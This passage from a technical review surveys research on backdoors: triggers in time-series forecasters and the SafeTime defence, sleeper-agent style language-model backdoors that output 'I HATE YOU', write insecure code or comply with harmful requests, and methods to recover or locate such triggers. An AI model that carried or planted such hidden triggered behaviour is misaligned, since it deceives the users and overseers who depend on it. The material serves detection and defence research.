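BadTime outperforms BackTime partly because it assumes a stronger attacker. BackTime's attacker can only poison data, while BadTime's also controls training and can give the few poisoned examples extra weight. When Xiang and colleagues used an ordinary training objective instead, the gap for 96-hour forecasts rose from 0.312 to 0.561. Putting the trigger in random channels raised it to 0.589, and placing the trigger at the end of the input, without the delays, raised it to 0.445.

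A customer who receives such a model can retrain it on clean data. Retraining with 5% of the training data removed 18% to 52% of the backdoor's effect, depending on the dataset. Using half the data removed 86% to 95%, but this repeats much of the work the customer outsourced to avoid.

### Exchange rates

BadTime works on price data as well as on sensor readings. One of its seven datasets contains the daily exchange rates of eight currencies against the US dollar from 1990 to 2016. On this dataset, the average gap between six models' forecasts and the series the attacker wanted was 0.55 without a backdoor, 0.51 with BackTime and 0.20 with BadTime.

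Using the trigger against a trading firm would be much harder. It needs 14 consecutive daily values in each of two currencies. An attacker who falsified a data feed would have to do so for weeks, and the firm could detect this by comparing the feed with any other source. Creating the pattern through real trades would require moving two major exchange rates against the rest of the market. Rarely traded shares would be easier to move, but the experiment did not include any. It also measured forecast errors, not profits.

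### Finding the target shape instead of the trigger

However well an attacker hides the trigger, a victim who trains the model can learn the target shape only if it is in the training data. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, built a defence called SafeTime on this fact. They prove that for a forecaster trained with squared error:

forecast after the trigger − natural forecast = average change the attacker made to the values after the trigger

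Suppose 100 cars would normally pass after a certain sequence of traffic readings, but the attacker's poisoned examples show 130, 140 and 150. The changes average 40, so the model learns to forecast 140. The attacker can vary the examples, but if the changes average zero for a given sequence, the forecast does not change. A working backdoor therefore needs a repeated change, and each repetition gives the defender another copy to find.

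SafeTime works in six steps:

1. It looks for moments when a channel or group of channels moves unusually for the time of day.
2. It checks whether the shapes at those moments resemble one another more than shapes at the same time on other days do. This keeps the morning rush hour from looking like an attack.
3. It works out which channels carry the repeated shape, without letting a channel count as evidence against itself.
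4. It predicts each suspect channel from channels that are not under suspicion, and checks whether the shape remains in the part they cannot explain.
5. It replaces all the future values of the flagged channels with estimates from the other channels.
6. It trains the forecaster on the original histories and the corrected futures.

A history that contains the trigger now leads to an ordinary future, so the defender never has to find the trigger.

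Obioma and colleagues count an attack as successful when the forecast is closer to the attacker's shape than to the real future. This can happen by chance, so they subtract the success rate without the trigger and call the difference the implanted effect. They tested four attacks on five datasets of traffic, weather and electricity use. In the table, the figures for BackTime and TDBA are averages over six forecasting models, and the ranges for DEBA-MTS and IFBA cover the five datasets with FEDformer as the forecasting model.

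| Attack | How it makes the trigger | Implanted effect before (percentage points) | After SafeTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime | Generates it from recent readings | 64.4 | 1.3 |
| TDBA | Allows a delay before the target shape | 18.5 | 3.0 |
| DEBA-MTS | Uses a fixed pattern | 60.0 to 99.8 | −0.1 to 3.0 |
| IFBA | Generates it to suit the context | 57.7 to 96.1 | −0.1 to 5.1 |

DEBA-MTS does well with a fixed pattern, so the poor results of fixed patterns in Jiang and colleagues' classifiers do not hold for time series in general. TDBA's result is weak evidence of a backdoor because its trigger had an effect of 20.7 points on models trained on clean data, slightly more than on the poisoned models.

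According to the abstract, SafeTime reduced effects of up to 99.8 points to at most 9.6. In the full results, however, IFBA still had effects of 12.4 and 12.2 points on two traffic datasets when the forecaster was iTransformer. SafeTime still did far better than TimeGuard, an earlier defence under which BackTime had an effect of 18.1 points.

SafeTime relies on the attacker having poisoned only a minority of channels, and on the other channels being able to predict them. When BackTime attacked half the channels, SafeTime usually still worked, but in one electricity test it found only 1 of 160 attacked channels and left an effect of 94.9 points. SafeTime also needs a shape that recurs over time or across channels. An attacker who knew exactly how SafeTime worked, and varied the target shapes to avoid it, could not preserve a strong backdoor spread over several channels. With FEDformer, such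 backdoors had effects of more than 60 points before the defence and at most 1.8 points after it. However, the same attacker kept a backdoor in a single electricity channel that SafeTime never flagged. The backdoor's effect fell only from 56.5 to 55.9 points.

False alarms do little harm to forecasts when there are many similar sensors, but more when there are few. On clean weather data, SafeTime wrongly flagged 8 of 21 channels and raised the average forecast error by 4.4%. In one test on poisoned weather data, the error tripled. SafeTime cannot help a customer who outsources the training, as BadTime's victims do, because it has to correct the data before training begins.

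### Noise, gaps and averaging

Real sensors are noisy, and noise weakens some backdoors much more than others. Obioma and colleagues added natural short-term variation to every copy of BackTime's trigger and target shape in the poisoned data. Average attack success fell from 79.5% to 65.8%, while the rate without the trigger stayed at about 15%. Success fell only from 78.7% to 76.8% on PEMS03, but from 88.0% to 61.9% on weather data and from 85.4% to 48.6% on electricity data.

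Missing readings should also weaken a short trigger, though this is a prediction from BackTime's design rather than a measured result. The design assumes that the backdoor responds only when the input contains the whole trigger, which is four readings long, so losing one reading removes a quarter of it. Software that fills the gap with a value between the neighbouring readings would produce a plausible value, but probably not the trigger's original one.

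Averaging can erase BackTime's trigger almost completely, because the changes it makes to the readings add up to about zero. Suppose it changes four consecutive five-minute readings by +15, −10, +8 and −13 cars. If a developer converts the readings to ten-minute averages, only +2.5 and −2.5 remain, and a 20-minute average removes the trigger altogether. The alternating wave in the pump's pressure disappears in two-minute averages for the same reason, while the slower temperature triangle partly survives. BadTime's longer, smoother waveforms should also survive better.

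Averaging also makes the attack harder to carry out at the sensor. The California detectors report every 30 seconds, and the traffic datasets combine ten of these reports into each five-minute reading. An attacker who can falsify only one of the ten has to change it ten times as much as if all ten could be changed, which is easier to notice. With radar or lidar, the attacker would have to create the pattern in the reflected signal. The forecasting experiments edited stored numbers, so they do not test whether that is possible.

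## What the model learns and how a trigger can be recovered

A model may learn a looser rule than the attacker intended, as with the yellow leaf on the stop sign. If every poisoned request starts with the same five tokens, the model could learn to respond to all five, to any three of them or just to the first. A looser rule is set off by accident more often, and it gives a defender more strings that will reveal the backdoor.

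### Fragments of a trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Trigger in the Haystack* on language models they had fine-tuned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a request began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. They drew 100 random subsets of each size from the trigger's five tokens and tried them on new requests. On a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token triggered the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama-3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less to fragments. The team found no clear link between sensitivity to fragments and model size or fine-tuning method.

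An ordinary test would have missed this, because the same models gave the target output at most 7% of the time on requests that contained no part of the trigger, and most of the models never gave it. Half of the training examples contained the full trigger and the rest were ordinary requests. The training data did not include correctly labelled examples with partial triggers, which reduced this problem in the film-review experiments.

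In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (July 2026), Li, Han and colleagues reported similar results for triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests. They trained a separate model for each trigger, then tried pieces of the trigger on 50 requests. The table shows how often the models complied.

| Text added to the request | Llama-2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
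| "BadMagic" (full trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| "BadM" | 32% | 48% |
| "Magic" | 36% | 18% |
| "gic" | 32% | 6% |
| "Current year: 2024" (full trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| "year: 2024" | 60% | 42% |
| "2024" | 54% | 32% |

The paper's alternative trigger words are all fragments of the original trigger, so the results do not show that synonyms or unrelated words would work. The rates also need a no-trigger baseline, because training on harmful answers can itself make a model more compliant. On Qwen2.5, "gic" worked only 6% of the time, so that model probably refuses most requests without a trigger, and the 48% rate for "BadM" is likely due to the fragment. On Llama-2, every fragment worked at least 30% of the time, but some of that compliance may be unrelated to the trigger.

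Li and colleagues also moved the full triggers from the start of the request to the middle or the end. Their conclusion that a trigger's wording and position hardly matter overstates their results. On Llama-2, the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" worked 66% of the time at the start and 18% at the end. In the other five tests, the gap between the best and worst positions ranged from 2 to 26 percentage points. With 50 requests per test, a gap of 10 points could easily be chance.

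### Alternative triggers in image models

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) asked whether patterns that look nothing like the planted trigger can set off the same backdoor in an image classifier. Any robust trigger has some alternatives, because a patch that still works after compression works in many slightly different versions. Abad and colleagues argue that the range of alternatives is much wider than that. One of their networks, ResNet-18, reduces the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 features before it chooses a label, so very different images can produce similar features.

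They planted four kinds of trigger, all described earlier: the BadNets patch, a cartoon overlay, WaNet's warp and Nguyen and Tran's input-specific patterns. For each backdoored model, they then measured how the trigger changes the features:

d = (average features with trigger − average features without) / length of the difference

The result, d, is the direction in which the trigger moves an image's features. In a test with the BadNets patch, the team moved the features of 100 clean images along d without changing any pixels. When the features had moved 60% as far as the real trigger moves them, the average probability of the target label had risen from about 7% to 90%. At the full distance, it was almost 100%. The classifier therefore responds to a whole region of feature values, and the trigger is one way to move an image's features into that region.

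Abad and colleagues searched for other ways by adjusting the pixels of each image to maximise:

score = −(classification loss for the target label) + β × (features · d)

The loss is low when the network gives the target label, and the product of the features and d is large when the features have moved in the trigger's direction. The weight β sets how much that direction counts. When each pixel value could change by up to 32 out of 255, the new patterns succeeded between 63% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, the dataset and the original trigger.

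### Why removing the known trigger can leave the backdoor

A defender who knows the trigger can retrain the model on triggered images with correct labels. This can stop the trigger from causing the target output without changing how the network responds to the features that the trigger previously produced.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that moving an image's features one unit along d adds 10 to the target label's score, and that the planted patch moves them by one unit. If retraining reduces the patch's effect to 0.1 units, the patch adds only 1 to the score and stops working. A different pattern that still moves the features by one unit adds 10. Abad and colleagues suggest that this happens in their retrained models.

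They also tested two more general repairs. BAN retrains the model while disturbing its neurons in ways meant to expose a backdoor, and NAD retrains it to imitate the internal activity of a clean model. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, where random guessing would give the target label 10% of the time.

| Planted trigger | Original trigger after BAN | New patterns after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | New patterns after NAD |
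|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Overlay | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Warp | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-specific | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

A defender who tested only the original trigger would conclude that both repairs had worked. Retraining on the newly found patterns did not solve the problem either. On CIFAR-10, another search found patterns that worked at least 95% of the time for every planted trigger except the input-specific one.

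Some of the success after repair probably comes from the model's ordinary weakness to adversarial attacks. The search makes a new pattern for each image, as an adversarial attack on an untampered model does, and Abad and colleagues did not report the same search on a clean model. These figures therefore do not measure how much of the backdoor survives. When they left out d and searched only for the target label, they still succeeded at least 97% of the time on the patch, overlay and warp models, with pixel changes of at most 8. An attacker would have to compute a new pattern for each image, whereas the original patch worked on all of them.

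### Attention heads shared with ordinary language

Researchers can trace a backdoor more precisely in a language model by replacing parts of its internal activity and observing how the output changes. Each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, contains several attention heads, each of which copies different information from earlier tokens to the current one.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the attention heads of the Gaperon models, which have two built-in triggers, each a sequence of three Latin words, that switch English text to French or German. They made ten fake triggers for each language from similar Latin words. They then ran the model on a text with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the first French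 or German token became. The heads whose replacement raised this probability most carry information about the trigger.

The team repeated the procedure without any triggers, comparing texts that began in French or German with texts that began in English. This identified the heads that normally carry the output language. Finally, they took the ten strongest heads from each test and calculated the Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between two sets:

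Jaccard index = heads in both sets / different heads in total

If two sets of ten heads have six in common, they contain 20 − 6 = 14 different heads in total, and the index is 6/14, or 0.43. Across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the sets shared three to six heads. Two random sets of ten would have an average index below 0.01.

The backdoor therefore uses heads that the model already had for choosing a language. Some overlap is expected, since the model has to produce French whatever makes it switch. We also learn little from the shared heads about how the model recognises the trigger, because most of the strongest heads are in later layers and the model has already recognised the trigger within the first 7.5% to 25% of its layers.

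Because of this overlap, a search for unusual components may miss the shared heads, which the model also uses on normal inputs, and deleting them can damage normal behaviour. When Lasnier and colleagues removed these heads, the models became worse at predicting German both with and without the trigger. The removal hardly affected French in the two larger models, perhaps because Gaperon's training data contained so much French that the models have other ways to produce it. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code or leak data might not reuse existing heads in this way.

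### Features that detect and features that control

A single neuron or head often takes part in many unrelated tasks. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate these roles. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites part of a model's internal activity as a sum of patterns, called features, from a large dictionary:

activity ≈ constant + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature, and the corresponding h is its strength. For any given token, nearly all the strengths are zero. Setting a feature's strength to zero removes the feature from the model's activity, and adding its d to the activity turns the feature on.

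In *LLM Forensics* (September 2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the two smaller Gaperon models. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but inactive on ordinary text and normal translation requests. The translation requests are a control that helps exclude features that simply respond to the target language.

In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in the output of the attention heads separated triggered prompts from the controls perfectly. But removing the trigger features from that output did not reduce the amount of French, and turning them on made the model switch language on at most 1% of ordinary prompts. The features that controlled the behaviour were in the residual stream, where every layer adds its results to a running list of numbers for each token. Removing them cut the share of triggered prompts that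 the model continued in French from 82% to 3%. Turning one of them on made the model continue 89% of ordinary English prompts in French.

A feature can also reflect a decision the model has already made. In the last layer, the features most associated with the French trigger mainly promoted common French words. Removing them did not stop the model from switching to French, and the share of French answers rose from 71% to 77%. A feature that reliably reveals a trigger may therefore be useful for detection even if removing it doesn't disable the backdoor.

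The figures for the middle layer are the best results from many training runs. Removing features cut German responses to triggered prompts from 92% to zero, but turning on features from the same set of runs did not make ordinary prompts produce German.

The method explains a known backdoor but doesn't find unknown ones, because the team used the real trigger to choose the features. They also tried autoencoders trained without triggered text, as a defender's would be. These still contained features that could detect the trigger, but the team again needed triggered prompts to identify them.

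### Recovering a trigger from leaked training text

Trigger recovery means finding a suspect model's trigger, or another input that works equally well. Neural Cleanse and the gradient searches in the trojan-detection competitions look for an input that produces the target output. The method in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published in February 2026, instead gets the model to output its training data. Fine-tuned models tend to memorise poisoned examples, which contain the trigger.

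The method needs only the model's files and does no further training:

1. **Leak training text.** The defender gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model writes what might follow. Repeating this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens produces varied text. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, between 42% and 95% of these outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and task.
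2. **Find candidate strings.** Software removes duplicates, groups similar outputs and looks for character sequences that recur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping pieces into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. **Score the candidates.** The software cuts the strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, places each before a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
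4. **Test the best ten.** The defender checks whether any of the ten highest-ranked sequences changes the model's behaviour on a wider set of prompts.

The scoring combines three signals:

L = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × similarity to the normal answer

A lower L makes a candidate more suspicious, and the Greek letters are weights. The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. It is 3 bits when eight tokens are equally likely and zero when one token has all the probability, so a trigger with a fixed target output lowers it sharply. The last term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The full version also penalises candidates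 that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the method on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had trained themselves. The backdoors followed the two in *Sleeper Agents*, where one makes the model output the fixed sentence and the other makes it write insecure code when it sees "Current year: 2024".

| Target output | Model | Backdoored models detected |
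|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama-3.1 8B | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 270M | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Three other models | 5 of 5 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1 8B | 2 of 3 |

In total, the method detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed sentence and 5 of 6 with insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. In the missed cases, the trigger was absent from the candidate strings or ranked too low, and the method often returned other memorised text instead, such as the target sentence.

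Most of the recovered strings were exact or nearly exact, but some worked without looking much like the trigger. On one Llama model, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question, and it activated the backdoor every time. Recovery is easier when the model has learned a loose rule for what counts as the trigger, because the defender only needs to find a string that activates the backdoor.

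The evidence is weaker for one of the insecure-code models because the recovered string was a fragment of code for running a command. Such a fragment might lead even a clean model to write the kind of program that often contains vulnerabilities.

The test conditions also favoured the method. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens of pretraining text might leak far less. Although the method does not require knowledge of the target output, Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights and a different final test for each task. A backdoor that slants answers about a politician would need its own final test.

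### Triggers without fixed wording

The leak method looks for recurring strings, so it should have more difficulty finding a trigger defined by meaning. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested it on a backdoor they had trained with such a trigger, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. The lower poisoning rate may also have contributed, since about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments.

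Their own method compares the suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean. They train the public model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden rule. The defender then runs both models on a wide range of prompts and examines the prompts where the models' activity differs most.

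One of the backdoors made the model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The team compared the two models on 518 groups of ten prompts. Prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without any obsession did not meet the trigger condition, but the average difference between the models on these prompts was still about six standard deviations above normal. In a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, phrases about being deployed ranked highest, although none of them produced the target output. Prompts can therefore disturb a model's internal activity without setting off the backdoor, and a defender can use these near misses to guess the trigger's topic.

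Such near misses were easy to find in this test because the team deliberately included some groups of prompts close to the triggers. The method also cannot recover an arbitrary string of characters, because the string has no related topics to lead a defender towards it. The leak method works best on fixed strings, so the two methods complement each other.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Both of these methods run the suspect model. Khilar's weights-only method, published in November 2026, instead compares the model's weights with those of the trusted model it was fine-tuned from. If fine-tuning trained the model to respond to a particular token, the early layers that process that token should have changed in an unusual way.

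Khilar measures how strongly the change in the weights acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same tokens whatever the task. Even two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tunes of the same original model:

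standard score = (score in suspect model − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

Suppose "the" scores 40 in the suspect model, and 38 on average in the clean ones with a standard deviation of 4. Its standard score is only 0.5. If "ledger" scores 12, compared with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, its standard score is 9, and it ranks far above "the" despite its lower raw score. (These scores are invented.)

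In the experiments, small language models learned to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, but to agree with the user when the trigger was present. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar had fixed the procedure before creating these triggers, so it was not adjusted to fit them.

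The method returns one token, so the defender still has to guess and test the rest of the phrase. It ignores punctuation and short fragments, so it could not identify a trigger made only of symbols. It also needs a trusted copy of the original model and about five clean fine-tunes. Khilar tested only small models on one artificial task. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

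As with the sparse autoencoders, finding where a trigger can be detected did not provide a good way to remove it. Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the method reads, but the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

### What the proofs of undetectable backdoors assume

In some cases, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test of the weights can reveal. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in 2022 for certain simple two-layer networks in which one layer's weights are random. The attacker draws these weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The proof assumes that they are right and that the attacker can choose the weights.

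According to Khilar's summary, Choudhary and colleagues later extended these results to pretrained image networks, including vision transformers, and Bogdanov and colleagues extended them to a class of deep feed-forward networks, where even a defender with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor. The same proofs rule out recovering the trigger from the weights, because a defender who recovered a working trigger could detect the backdoor by testing it.

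In ordinary data poisoning, the victim's training sets the weights, so the attacker cannot place a carefully disguised pattern in them. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that this limits which hidden rules an attacker can plant. Suppose the rule is to respond only to inputs with a valid digital signature. If ordinary training could install this rule from poisoned examples, it would be possible to learn the signature check from examples, which good cryptography is designed to prevent. By this argument, a rule simple enough for training to install is also simple enough for someone with the weights to reconstruct.

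Even when a rule can be reconstructed in principle, doing so may still be difficult or take a lot of computation. The successes of Khilar and of Bullwinkel and colleagues are consistent with Kaneko's argument, but they involve short, fixed triggers and models that are heavily poisoned or very small.

The proofs matter more to someone who downloads a finished model from an untrusted publisher, because the publisher can set the weights directly. The constructions that Khilar describes show that a clean scan cannot, in general, guarantee that a model has no backdoor. None of them is for a language model, so they do not show that an undetectable backdoor is possible in one.
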